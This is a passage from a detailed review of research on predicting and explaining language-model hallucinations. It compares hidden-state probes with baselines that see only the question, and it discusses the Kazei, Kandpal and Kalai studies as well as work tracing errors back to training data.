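In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well the question alone can predict errors. They ran each question through a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, far too few to store many of the facts, and trained a classifier on the encoder's output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama's hidden states, yet its AUROC was 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of questions about facts from a knowledge base, and between 0.67 and 0.70 on five other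 datasets.

A probe on Llama's hidden states reached 0.89 on ParaRel, just 0.06 higher than the question-only classifier. The probe's score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the model represents whether it has the answer.

That difference is only a rough measure of what the hidden state adds. The small encoder may miss properties of the question that Llama represents, so even the 0.06 could partly reflect the question. The difference could also be too small, because models learn more facts about famous subjects and the subtraction removes any signal that fame and stored knowledge share. A difference of zero would therefore not prove that the model has no internal sign of missing knowledge.

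### Matching, strata and balanced classes

The most direct remedy is to pair each wrong answer with a correct one from the same relation about an equally popular subject. In the example of 1,000 questions, this gives 100 pairs from the famous group and 100 from the obscure group. Fame then no longer predicts whether an answer is correct, but the pairing discards 600 of the 1,000 answers.

The answers that remain after matching are also less typical. Suppose the model guesses correctly 5% of the time when it doesn't know the answer. Lucky guesses then make up about 5% of all its correct answers but 11% of those in the matched sample, because half of that sample concerns obscure subjects. Matching also raises the share of wrong answers that are about famous subjects, where grading errors are most common, from a fifth to half.

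Analysing each stratum separately avoids the need for pairs, but it can leave too few correct answers to train a probe. With 16 relations and five levels of popularity, PopQA's 14,000 questions fall into 80 strata of 175 questions on average, and a model that is right 15% of the time would give about 26 correct answers in each. Wider strata contain more answers, but an "obscure" group that includes everyone with fewer than 1,000 monthly views mixes people with 10 views and people with 900.

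Researchers also often balance the classes, keeping equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so that a detector can't score well by always predicting the more common outcome. On PopQA, Kazei found that Qwen3-4B was wrong on about 85% of the questions it attempted, so a detector that always predicted an error would be 85% accurate. Balancing does not control for difficulty. The example at the start already has 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, and fame still predicts whether an answer is correct 80% of the time.

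### Baselines from the question

A researcher can keep the whole sample by using a prompt-feature baseline, which is a classifier trained on the question's text and other properties. The researcher tests it on the same questions as the probe and reports how much better the probe does. This takes little effort, but any probe looks good against a poor baseline.

A common baseline is a classifier that uses TF-IDF, which represents a question by the words in it and gives rarer words more weight. The classifier can learn that "What is George Rankin's occupation?" is about an occupation, but not that Rankin is obscure, because his surname occurs in hardly any other question. For PopQA, a fair baseline should therefore also include the relation and the subject's page views.

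*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) used a task in which a model had to draw conclusions from premises. A baseline with four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, outperformed every probe that read the model's state before it answered when the researchers tested them on different data.

### New templates and new datasets

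Splitting the questions randomly into training and test sets puts the same templates in both. A probe can then learn that the model usually fails on questions about films' producers and apply this to new films. Testing on relations that were left out of the training set prevents this. Each person should also appear in only one set, since a probe that has learned that the model fails on one fact about George Rankin may predict failure on another.

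Seo and colleagues separated the domains in this way on ParaRel. The question-only classifier fell from 0.83 to 0.58, so most of its earlier success came from recognising domains. The hidden-state probe fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The model's confidence in its first token when told to answer in one word, used alone, now did slightly better than the probe, at 0.73.

The probe's AUROC lead over the question-only classifier grew from 0.06 to 0.13, and Seo and colleagues infer that the probe made more use of information about the model. This is uncertain because AUROC differences aren't equivalent at different levels, and improving on 0.83 may be harder than improving on 0.58. A low score on a new domain can also mean that the model represents missing knowledge differently there rather than not at all.

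Testing on an entirely different dataset is stricter. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used trivia questions to train probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly from its hidden state before the answer begins. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes also predicted success on other knowledge datasets and outperformed the models' own stated confidence. The researchers conclude that the signal reflects more than the quirks of one dataset.

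A probe that transfers between datasets may still be detecting the difficulty of the question rather than the model's state. Models answer better on famous subjects in both PopQA and TriviaQA, so a probe that detects fame should transfer between them. Transfer rules out shortcuts that exist in only one dataset, but a researcher still needs to compare the transferred probe with a transferred baseline.

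### Comparisons on the same question

Difficulty can't explain a difference between two answers to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used this fact to test a 2.6-billion-parameter model on logic problems. Kirin trained a probe to predict correctness from the model's hidden states during the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only replies that hadn't yet stated an answer. Across 1,164 questions, token confidence and simple question features predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. But when one reply to a question was correct and another wrong, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

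With so few pairs, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points. A language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the visible text did about as well, so the information may not be specific to the hidden states. The comparison also excludes questions on which a model always makes the same mistake. It requires a hidden state from after the reply has begun, because the state before the first token is the same for every sample.

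Researchers can also compare two models on the same questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) hid the answers and had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each predict which questions it and the other model would get right. Each model was about as good at predicting the other's success as its own, which suggests that they mostly relied on the question.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out a problem with such tests. A probe on one model's states can predict another model's results simply because the two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions. They therefore looked only at questions on which the models disagreed. Probes on a model's own states then had a consistent advantage over probes on the other model's states for factual questions, but not for mathematics.

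This is some of the better evidence that hidden states contain information about factual answers beyond general difficulty. The drawback is again a small and unusual sample. If two models disagree on 10% of 1,000 questions, only 100 remain. The text of a question can also still help predict which model will be right. For example, if one model has seen more writing about films, it is more likely to be the correct one when the question contains the word "film".

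### Kazei's question set

Kazei built his experiments around this problem. His question set, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema: 143 about well-known facts from before the models' training cutoff (the date when their training data ends), 153 about obscure facts from before it, and 488 about later events.

The obscure questions matter most to the design. If a test contained only well-known old facts and recent events, the correct answers would be almost the same set as the answers about old facts, and a probe could score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The obscure questions concern facts that probably appeared in a model's training data but that it often gets wrong, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B named another actor instead of Rod Steiger. It correctly answered 62% of the well-known questions, 33%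 of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those about later events.

Kazei reduced each hidden state to 16 numbers and trained a linear probe on them. He compared the probe with four baselines. One used TF-IDF, and another used features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned. A third added the question's domain to those features, and the fourth also added its category. The fourth is a demanding comparison because the category reflects how hard Kazei expected the question to be. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B as percentages, using the layer where the probe did best.

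| Distinction | Always the commoner label | Best baseline | Probe | Probe's margin over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong, all | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong, after the cutoff | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

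On questions from before the cutoff, the probe scores 32 points above always guessing the more common label, but only 3 points above the baseline. All three margins for correctness are within the variation between test batches.

Simple text features correctly predict whether the model succeeds on 83% of the obscure questions, largely because they identify the template a question came from. Kazei generated many questions from templates with a year to fill in, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?", and the model did much better on some subjects than others. Before the cutoff, it got 77% of the history questions right but only 27% of those about cinema.

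### PopQA and TriviaQA

Kazei drew samples of 800 questions from each of PopQA and TriviaQA, randomly balanced the classes 30 times, and averaged the margins. On PopQA, the correctness probe beat the best baseline by 24.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, but by only 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA, the margins were 21.3 points for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen.

Size doesn't seem to be the reason, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its margin on PopQA was 5.8. Kazei suggests post-training is responsible. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently and incorrectly, while the technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe nothing similar.

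These margins come from an analysis that counted refusals as incorrect. Llama refused to answer 62.9% of the PopQA questions, compared with 1.7% for Qwen3-1.7B, so a probe could have done well on Llama by recognising refusals. Kazei repeated the analysis without refusals, again with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The figures are percentages.

| Dataset and model | Probe | Best baseline | Margin |
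|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 82.4 | 61.6 | 20.8 |
| PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 79.2 | 75.9 | 3.3 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 | 56.5 | 17.7 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 69.4 | 60.0 | 9.4 |

Llama's margin on PopQA fell only from 24.9 to 20.8, so most of it doesn't come from refusals. The comparison isn't exact, because the 24.9 is based on substring grading and the 20.8 on a model grader. But Kazei reran the analysis with both kinds of label on the same pipeline, and Llama stayed ahead.

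Kazei concludes that Llama's hidden states contain much richer information about correctness than Qwen's, and says that Llama's lower baseline doesn't explain the gap between the two models' margins (probe score minus baseline score). His own figures suggest that it explains most of the gap on PopQA, where Llama's probe scores only 3 points higher than Qwen's, while its baseline scores 14 points lower. About four fifths of that gap therefore comes from Qwen's errors being easier to predict from the question. On TriviaQA, the baselines account for less than half of the gap.

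Sample size may have contributed, because word-based classifiers need many examples and Kazei had 102 correct answers from Llama on PopQA, compared with 355 from Qwen. It can't be the whole reason, because Qwen3-4B had only 129 examples per class and its margin was still small. A more likely reason is that the models differ in how often they refuse to answer. Qwen answers nearly everything, so many of its correct answers may be guesses in easy relations, and a text classifier can recognise those relations from the template. Llama withholds many answers, probably including such guesses. Kazei didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the margin partly measures how cautious a model is.

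None of Kazei's baselines includes page views, but Llama's hidden states very likely contain information about how well known a subject is. Some of the 20.8 points may therefore reflect the subject's popularity, which would be easy to test by adding page views to the baseline.

#### Does Llama's signal transfer?

Kazei also trained a correctness probe on each of the three datasets and tested it unchanged on the other two. Within a dataset, Llama's probes were 18.9 points more accurate than a baseline that always predicts the more common label. On a new dataset they were 15.2 points more accurate, which is 81% of the original margin. The probes for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B were, on average, less accurate than this baseline on a new dataset. Gemma's probe from ConfabQA was only 38% accurate on PopQA, where the baseline would have been 80% accurate.

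The 81% is a share of the probe's margin over always guessing the more common label, not of its margin over predicting from the question's text, so it doesn't show that 81% of the 24.9 points would remain. Refusals may also explain much of the transfer. On ConfabQA, they made up 92% of Llama's replies that weren't correct, and Llama refused most PopQA questions too. A probe that detects upcoming refusals would do well on both datasets, and Kazei reports no transfer test that excludes refusals.

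### A signal for refusing

The clearest results are for distinguishing refusals from wrong answers. On ConfabQA, the probe beat the best baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma. The margin for Llama was only 2.2 points, but Llama gave so few wrong answers that always predicting a refusal was already 92% accurate. On PopQA and TriviaQA, where Llama's replies were more varied, a probe for refusals beat the baseline by 18.4 and 25.4 points.

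All of Qwen's refusals concerned events after the cutoff, so a probe might have detected only the recent dates. But when Kazei compared refusals only with wrong answers about the same period, the margin was larger, at 9.6 points.

The probe may detect how the model is about to begin its answer, rather than that it lacks a fact. Qwen's refusals nearly all began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the last layer's state directly determines the first word. When Kazei checked which words the probe's direction made more likely, the top ten were all versions of "as".

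Kazei then pushed Qwen's hidden state towards refusal on questions it had answered wrongly. With a strong push, nearly every reply opened like a refusal, but only about a third ended up refusing. For example, Qwen had originally named Luis Llosa as the director of the film *Emilia Pérez*, instead of Jacques Audiard. After the push, it began "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez, which is also wrong.

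Making the model start with "As", without changing its hidden state, turned about as many wrong answers into refusals as the push did. This suggests that the push worked mainly by changing the first word. Pushes in random directions had much less effect, so the direction matters. After a strong push towards refusal, about half of the originally correct replies still contained the right answer. Together with the result of the opposite push, described earlier, this supports Kazei's view that the direction controls how a reply opens, not which facts the model has stored.

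He found no comparable direction for correctness. Strong pushes along the correctness probe's direction corrected 17% of wrong answers, but so did equally strong pushes in the opposite direction. Most of these changes affected the same few questions, which suggests that the model had been close to a right answer on them and that any disturbance could produce it.

### No feature for confabulation

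Kazei also used a sparse autoencoder to search Qwen's states for features of confabulation. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, with 50 active at a time. One feature that promoted the opening words of a refusal was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers. In a test on 30 wrong replies, pushing the state along this feature alone made all of them open like refusals.

He found nothing similar for wrong answers. The feature that best separated them from correct answers responded to words about awards. It was active on 22% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, probably because Qwen did badly on questions about old Best Picture winners. The feature was a sign of a difficult topic, but someone who looked only at those percentages might have mistaken it for a confabulation feature.

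Kazei suggests that a confabulation in Qwen is an ordinary attempt to answer with the fact missing. That fits the results, but the search can't rule out a more specific signal. Other developers had trained the autoencoder on the base version of Qwen, and it captured only half the variation in the chat version's states. A signal might also be spread over many features or appear only once the model has begun its answer.

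### How reliable are these results?

Kazei's work is a single-author preprint, and none of the four models he tested has more than 4 billion parameters. Much larger models may or may not give similar results, especially since two models of similar size differed so much.

The gold answers need more checking. Kazei marked 384 as verified from their listed sources alone and left the other 400 unverified. A later automated audit of those 400 flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise and 43 as ambiguous. Some of the verified questions have errors too. One asks which 1971 novel by Walker Percy won the National Book Award and gives *Love in the Ruins* as the gold answer, but Percy won for *The Moviegoer*, in 1962.

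Qwen3-1.7B graded the replies, including its own. Gemini, with web search, gave the same label in 87% of cases and was usually stricter when the two disagreed. Kazei had also used Gemini to write the questions and answers, so Gemini may have missed its own mistakes. The probes still outperformed the TF-IDF baseline with Gemini's labels, so the choice of grader probably doesn't explain the main findings on ConfabQA.

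The audit found 63 groups of near-duplicate questions, and Kazei didn't keep such questions together when he divided the sample. This probably helped the baselines as well as the probes, so its effect on the margins is unclear.

### Reading the answer instead of the question

Kazei's probes read the hidden state before the answer begins. They can detect that the model is likely to fail, but not that a particular name is wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, also probed the words that make up the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They excluded refusals and tested four versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA for the chat versions:

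| Detector | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 |

At the end of the question, the state can reflect only the question and what the model is about to do, so difficulty could account for much of the 0.76 or 0.77. The probe does better at the answer, so the state there contains something more. For Llama, though, the probe was only 0.04 better than the lowest token score, which doesn't require a probe.

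Orgad and colleagues compared their probes with confidence scores but not with a classifier that saw only the text. For probes on the answer, that classifier should see the answer as well as the question, because an unusual or badly formed answer may itself be a sign of error. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that simple features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.818 for hidden states. The models in that study often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Answer length should help less on PopQA, where a wrong occupation looks much like a right one.

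Text features sometimes predict correctness poorly. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a classifier using the words and lengths of both question and answer reached only 0.585 when predicting whether a model's second answer was correct. But it used just 100 word features for each text, which would hardly capture how well known a subject is.

#### Transfer and types of error

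Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other nine datasets. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely did better than the lowest token score. No result could fall below 0.5, because they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 to allow for signals that reverse direction on a new dataset. Probes did transfer between some tasks that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA and a set of questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth instead of a universal one. For factual questions, shared difficulty could produce the same pattern.

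They also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes on hidden states to recognise different patterns in the answers. The probes were good at identifying questions on which a model gave more than ten different answers (0.84 to 0.90), but worst at identifying those on which it mostly repeated the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67), which are the errors that look most confident.

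#### Choosing between answers

In another test, Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose one of the 30 answers to each question. This improved accuracy, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer. The difficulty of the question can't explain this improvement, just as it can't explain the rankings in *Inside-Out*.

Suresh and colleagues likewise trained their probes on several answers to each question, which encourages a probe to learn more than the question's difficulty. But a probe can still raise a single AUROC computed over all questions by recognising the hard ones. It is therefore better to test whether the probe can choose among answers to the same question.

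A probe might still favour candidates that are famous or closely associated with the subject. A researcher could test for this by comparing the probe with a classifier that receives each candidate's page views and the number of articles that mention both the candidate and the subject.

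## What the comparison can show about the causes of hallucination

Comparing correct and wrong answers shows how the two groups differ, but inferring a cause from a difference requires further premises. The comparison alone doesn't establish that rarity causes errors, even though errors are more common on rare subjects. Nor does it establish that the difference in hidden states between the groups produces the errors. Short factual questions yield many hallucinations, but whatever explains them there may not explain hallucination in general.

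### Does rarity cause errors?

The argument from rarity has four premises:

1. Models make more errors on rare subjects.
2. For rare subjects, fewer training documents contain the answer.
3. This shortage lowers accuracy, rather than something else about the questions.
4. A model that can't produce the right answer gives a wrong one.

PopQA supports premise 1, but its page views are only a stand-in for training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested premises 2 and 3 on the training text itself. They used software to find names in 2.1 terabytes of text, then counted the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They read one such document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that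 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions whose subject and answer appeared together in about 10 training documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000 such documents. How often the subject appeared, with or without the answer, also predicted accuracy, but not among questions with fewer than five such documents. Frequent mentions of a subject therefore don't seem to help much if the particular fact is rare.

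Rare questions might simply be harder. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues looked at people who answered the same kind of question with the relevant text in front of them. These people did best on the rarest facts, so the questions weren't harder to understand. (Since they could read the answer, this doesn't tell us whether the facts are harder to remember.)

The strongest evidence for premise 3 comes from retraining. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, the web text collection mentioned earlier. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document that mentioned both subject and answer, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model already did badly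 on them. Both models answered the same questions, so the drop can't be due to the questions' wording or difficulty.

However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the new model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but an overall decline would affect those questions too. Comparing them with questions whose documents remained would have been better. Still, a slight decline is unlikely to explain a large drop on the best-documented questions. The experiment is good evidence that models need documents containing a fact to answer questions about it, though it doesn't measure how much each additional document helps.

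Kandpal and colleagues also extrapolated from BLOOM's results to estimate that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The recent results on rare facts described earlier make that estimate look too pessimistic, although *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent.

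### Why does the model answer at all?

The argument fails at premise 4. Never having read about George Rankin explains why a model doesn't produce "politician", but not why it produces "composer" instead of "I don't know". Kandpal and colleagues couldn't test this because they showed each model four solved questions before the real one and marked everything that didn't match the gold answer as wrong. Models that get similar shares of questions right can also differ widely in how many wrong answers they give, as o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA.

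To explain the errors of base models, Kalai and colleagues offer a theorem about facts that appear only once in the training text. They offer a separate explanation for why these errors persist after post-training.

#### A worked birthday example

Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of somebody's birthday, and 20 million of these are about people whose birthday appears only once. The *singleton rate*, *s*, is 0.20. *s* is also roughly the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source would be about somebody new, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A model has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing the new person's birthday. If it states birthdays as often as the text does, it will get nearly all of that 20% wrong.

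The people whose birthdays appear once in the training data help to estimate the model's error rate, but theirs aren't necessarily the birthdays it gets wrong. The model may have memorised all of them and still fail on people who never appear in the data.

For *N* training statements and *E* possible wrong answers, the bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. *E* is 364, so the second term is 0.005, and with *N* at 100 million the third is 0.015. The model's error rate must therefore be at least 18% minus *δ*. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The simple version given earlier, that the error rate is at least *s*, is therefore an approximation for very large training texts. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable training method can keep the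 error rate to about *s*, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be.

The remaining term, *δ*, measures calibration. For the statements to which the model assigns a probability above 1/*E* each, *δ* is the difference between their total probability under the model and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could fit the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

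The proof compares producing statements with judging them. In the judging test, half the birthday statements are true and half are false, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns that statement a probability above 1/*E*. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model produces errors at roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges statements in this test. When a birthday is unlearnable, the model can do little better than chance at judging it, so its misjudgement rate is near 50% and its error rate is near 100%.

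#### What the bound assumes

A model that replied "I don't know" to every question about a birthday would never be wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a model would have a very large *δ*, given that the training text usually states the date. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a calculator or a database of answered questions and declines everything else.

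The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that every possible answer is equally likely to be correct. False statements in the training text would probably raise the error rate. But the last assumption fits occupations less well than birthdays, because "politician" is right so often that a model can do well by guessing it.

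More importantly for PopQA, the bound also assumes that questions come up as often as their subjects do in training, so a celebrity counts for far more than Dominick Bellizzi, the obscure jockey. Each comes up once in PopQA, so a model's error rate on it could be well above *s*. Researchers therefore can't use the error rate in a sample of PopQA answers to check the theorem.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

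The bound doesn't cover chatbots, because post-training can teach a model to decline. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guesses to how developers test their models, because most tests score only accuracy and so reward guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined scored each answer as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

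They propose telling the model the scoring rule within the question. A prompt could tell it to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays on average only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. The 9-point penalty described earlier is the case *t* = 0.9, and for *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The preprint gives it as 2, which doesn't fit the formula.)

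This is an open rubric, meaning that the model can read how it will be scored. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, Georgia Tech announced a later version of the paper, for *Nature*, that includes an experiment on instructions to abstain. According to the guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the experiment puts all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models, varies the instructions about when to decline, and grades the replies with SimpleQA's own prompt.

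Such a test can show whether models adjust their refusals to a stated rule. The prompts that Pan, Xu and colleagues tried already changed refusal rates a great deal. But a change in refusals wouldn't show that accuracy-only scoring made the models guess in the first place. Showing that would require post-training two copies of one base model with different penalties for wrong answers and giving both the same questions.

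Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on data with enough "I don't know" replies that it declined almost every question. So post-training can largely determine whether a model answers. It remains unclear how much benchmark scores affect what developers choose to train.

Some evidence counts against benchmarks being the main cause of hallucination. Base models readily guess after seeing a few solved examples, without training on test scores. Claude 3 Haiku declined three quarters of SimpleQA's questions, although its developer faced the same leaderboards as other developers. In the Tulu 3 models, confident errors rose by 3.5 percentage points over post-training, but only 1 point came from the stage that used automatically checked rewards, which most resembles accuracy-only scoring.

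#### Published objections

*Incentives or Ontology* (2025) argues that hallucination is a structural consequence of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and that incentives affect only how it appears on the surface. But it describes Kalai and colleagues as blaming evaluation alone, when half of their paper explains why pretraining produces errors whatever the architecture. The transformer alone also cannot easily explain why models with the same basic design differ so much in how often they give wrong answers instead of declining. The paper's argument is more convincing against the idea that better scoring would be enough to eliminate hallucination, since even gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined half of SimpleQA's questions, got 26% wrong.

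*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position between the two, in which basic limits and flawed data guarantee some errors and evaluation adds to them. It also points to reward models, which score replies during post-training. If a reward model gives higher scores to long, confident replies, training will encourage invented detail regardless of leaderboards. I find this explanation at least as plausible as the one based on benchmarks, because a reward changes the model directly.

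### Tracing errors to the training data

A model can give two wrong answers of the same length and with the same confidence, one copied from a false web page and the other made up. The answers alone don't show this difference, so researchers have to search the training data to find it.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, did this for some of the errors in about 150,000 replies from 14 models. They classified false claims by what they found in large training corpora:

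- **Type A:** the correct fact was there, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** a false statement was there, or a true one that the model used out of context.
- **Type C:** neither was there, so the model made something up.

When models wrote Python programs that imported nonexistent packages, the package names often appeared verbatim in the corpora (type B). When models named the wrong universities for US senators, the right ones were often in the corpora (type A). A single explanation such as "the fact is rare" can't explain both kinds of error. Kalai and colleagues' bound doesn't apply to the package errors, since it assumes error-free training text.

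Type A shows only that the correct fact was in the corpus, not that the model learned it, and Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that a few documents are often not enough for a model to learn a fact. For type B, finding a false package name in a corpus doesn't prove that the model got it there. A model could easily invent a name like "utils" or "helpers" independently, and many programmers give their own files such names. The comparison also requires public corpora, and the training data of commercial models such as GPT-4 is not public.

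### Errors on facts the model knows

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) use a comparison that separates missing knowledge from other causes of hallucination more directly than a sample of answers can. They made 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes somebody who could be either scientist and then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In one example, a model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. It should choose Fermi, but the mention of relativity may lead it to Einstein.

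For each pair, they also asked two separate questions to check whether the model knew the deciding fact about each scientist. In another version, they included both scientists' profiles with the question. The figures are percentages. The last column gives the share of errors in the names-only version for which the model had answered both separate questions correctly.

| Model | Thinking | Wrong, names only | Wrong, with profiles | Errors with both facts known |
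|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9 | 0.2 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2 | 0 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2 | 3.4 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6 | 0 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5 | 0 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2 | 0 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8 | 0 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3 | 0 | 53 |

In most rows, more than half of the errors occurred although the model could state both facts when asked separately. Knowledge still mattered. With little thinking, Claude was wrong on 19% of the questions when it knew both facts and on 40% of the others. (Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the rest.)

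This is better evidence than many earlier tests provided that a model can make errors despite knowing the relevant facts, because the separate questions test the exact facts it needs. But the model could still answer those questions correctly by luck. If they were yes-or-no questions, a model guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

#### Fame as a control

The models' errors do not seem to come from simply picking the more famous scientist. Hu and colleagues measured fame from the page views, length and links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but the models made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong on 8.2% of them and 13.5% of the rest. Errors were also rarer when at least one of the two scientists was among the most famous 1%.

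This rules out a simple preference for famous names as the main explanation, but a weaker preference could still exist. Models have learned more about famous people, so they can more easily exclude one based on the deciding fact, and this may outweigh any preference for a familiar name. One could separate the two effects by comparing famous and obscure wrong candidates only on questions where the model has learned the deciding fact about both.

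Hu and colleagues suggest that specific associations, like the one between Einstein and relativity, override the deciding fact. They also present a theorem in which the wrong answer is the more likely one when its association is frequent enough in the training data. But the theorem assumes that the wording of the question doesn't change how plausible the two candidates are relative to each other, which comes close to assuming that the model ignores the deciding fact. They say they couldn't measure the frequencies because the training data is private. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

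The models had to choose one of two names, so the study doesn't test why a model answers when it could decline. It does show that a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks a relevant fact, at least when the question requires comparing two people.

### Do differences in hidden states produce errors?

Before concluding that a difference in hidden states produced the errors, researchers have to rule out that it only reflects differences between the questions. Matching the questions removes much of this problem, but not all of it. For example, a model may have learned the occupation of one obscure politician but not that of another with equal page views. Lacking that fact may both change the hidden state and cause the wrong answer. A probe would then separate the two cases even if the difference it detects has no effect on the answer.

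Researchers can test whether a hidden state causes hallucination by changing it and seeing what happens to the answer. In the experiments described earlier, shifting the hidden state in a particular direction made small models decline to answer more or less often, but Kazei found no comparable direction for correctness.

If pushing a model's internal state fails to correct an answer, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may never have learned the fact. A more informative test starts with questions the model gets right and pushes its state towards the one that accompanies errors. Almost any strong push can spoil an answer, so the test shows that this direction can cause errors only if it produces more of them than equally strong pushes in random directions. To show that the direction normally causes errors, one would also have to correct naturally occurring errors on facts the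 model has stored, again with random pushes for comparison.

Some evidence also suggests that a model can err without the usual difference. Hu and colleagues tested three hidden-state detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the questions about scientists. The detectors' AUROCs were between 0.57 and 0.66, and semantic entropy reached only 0.53. On questions where the model knew both facts, the best of the three detectors reached 0.73. By contrast, a probe reached 0.93 on LLaMA-3-8B's unassociated errors, which are wrong answers that hardly depend on the subject of the question. Whatever makes unassociated errors so easy to detect can't be what produces errors in general, because it seems to be weak or absent in many of the errors about scientists, though a better detector might find more.

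### From short questions to other tasks

A short closed-book question has one true answer, which the model can give in a few words if it recalls one fact. Many other tasks lack at least one of these features. Ravichander and colleagues tested models on nine tasks and found that no single task predicted well how much models hallucinate on the others. GPT-4's share of false claims ranged from 4% to 86%, depending on the task.

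The types of error also vary. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) classified the false passages in answers from the Arabic model Fanar-1-9B-Instruct. Of these, 58.9% contradicted a fact, as a wrong answer on PopQA does, 27.4% were inconsistent with the context, and 11.1% were fabrications. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from one model and the proportions differed between subject areas.

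#### Long biographies

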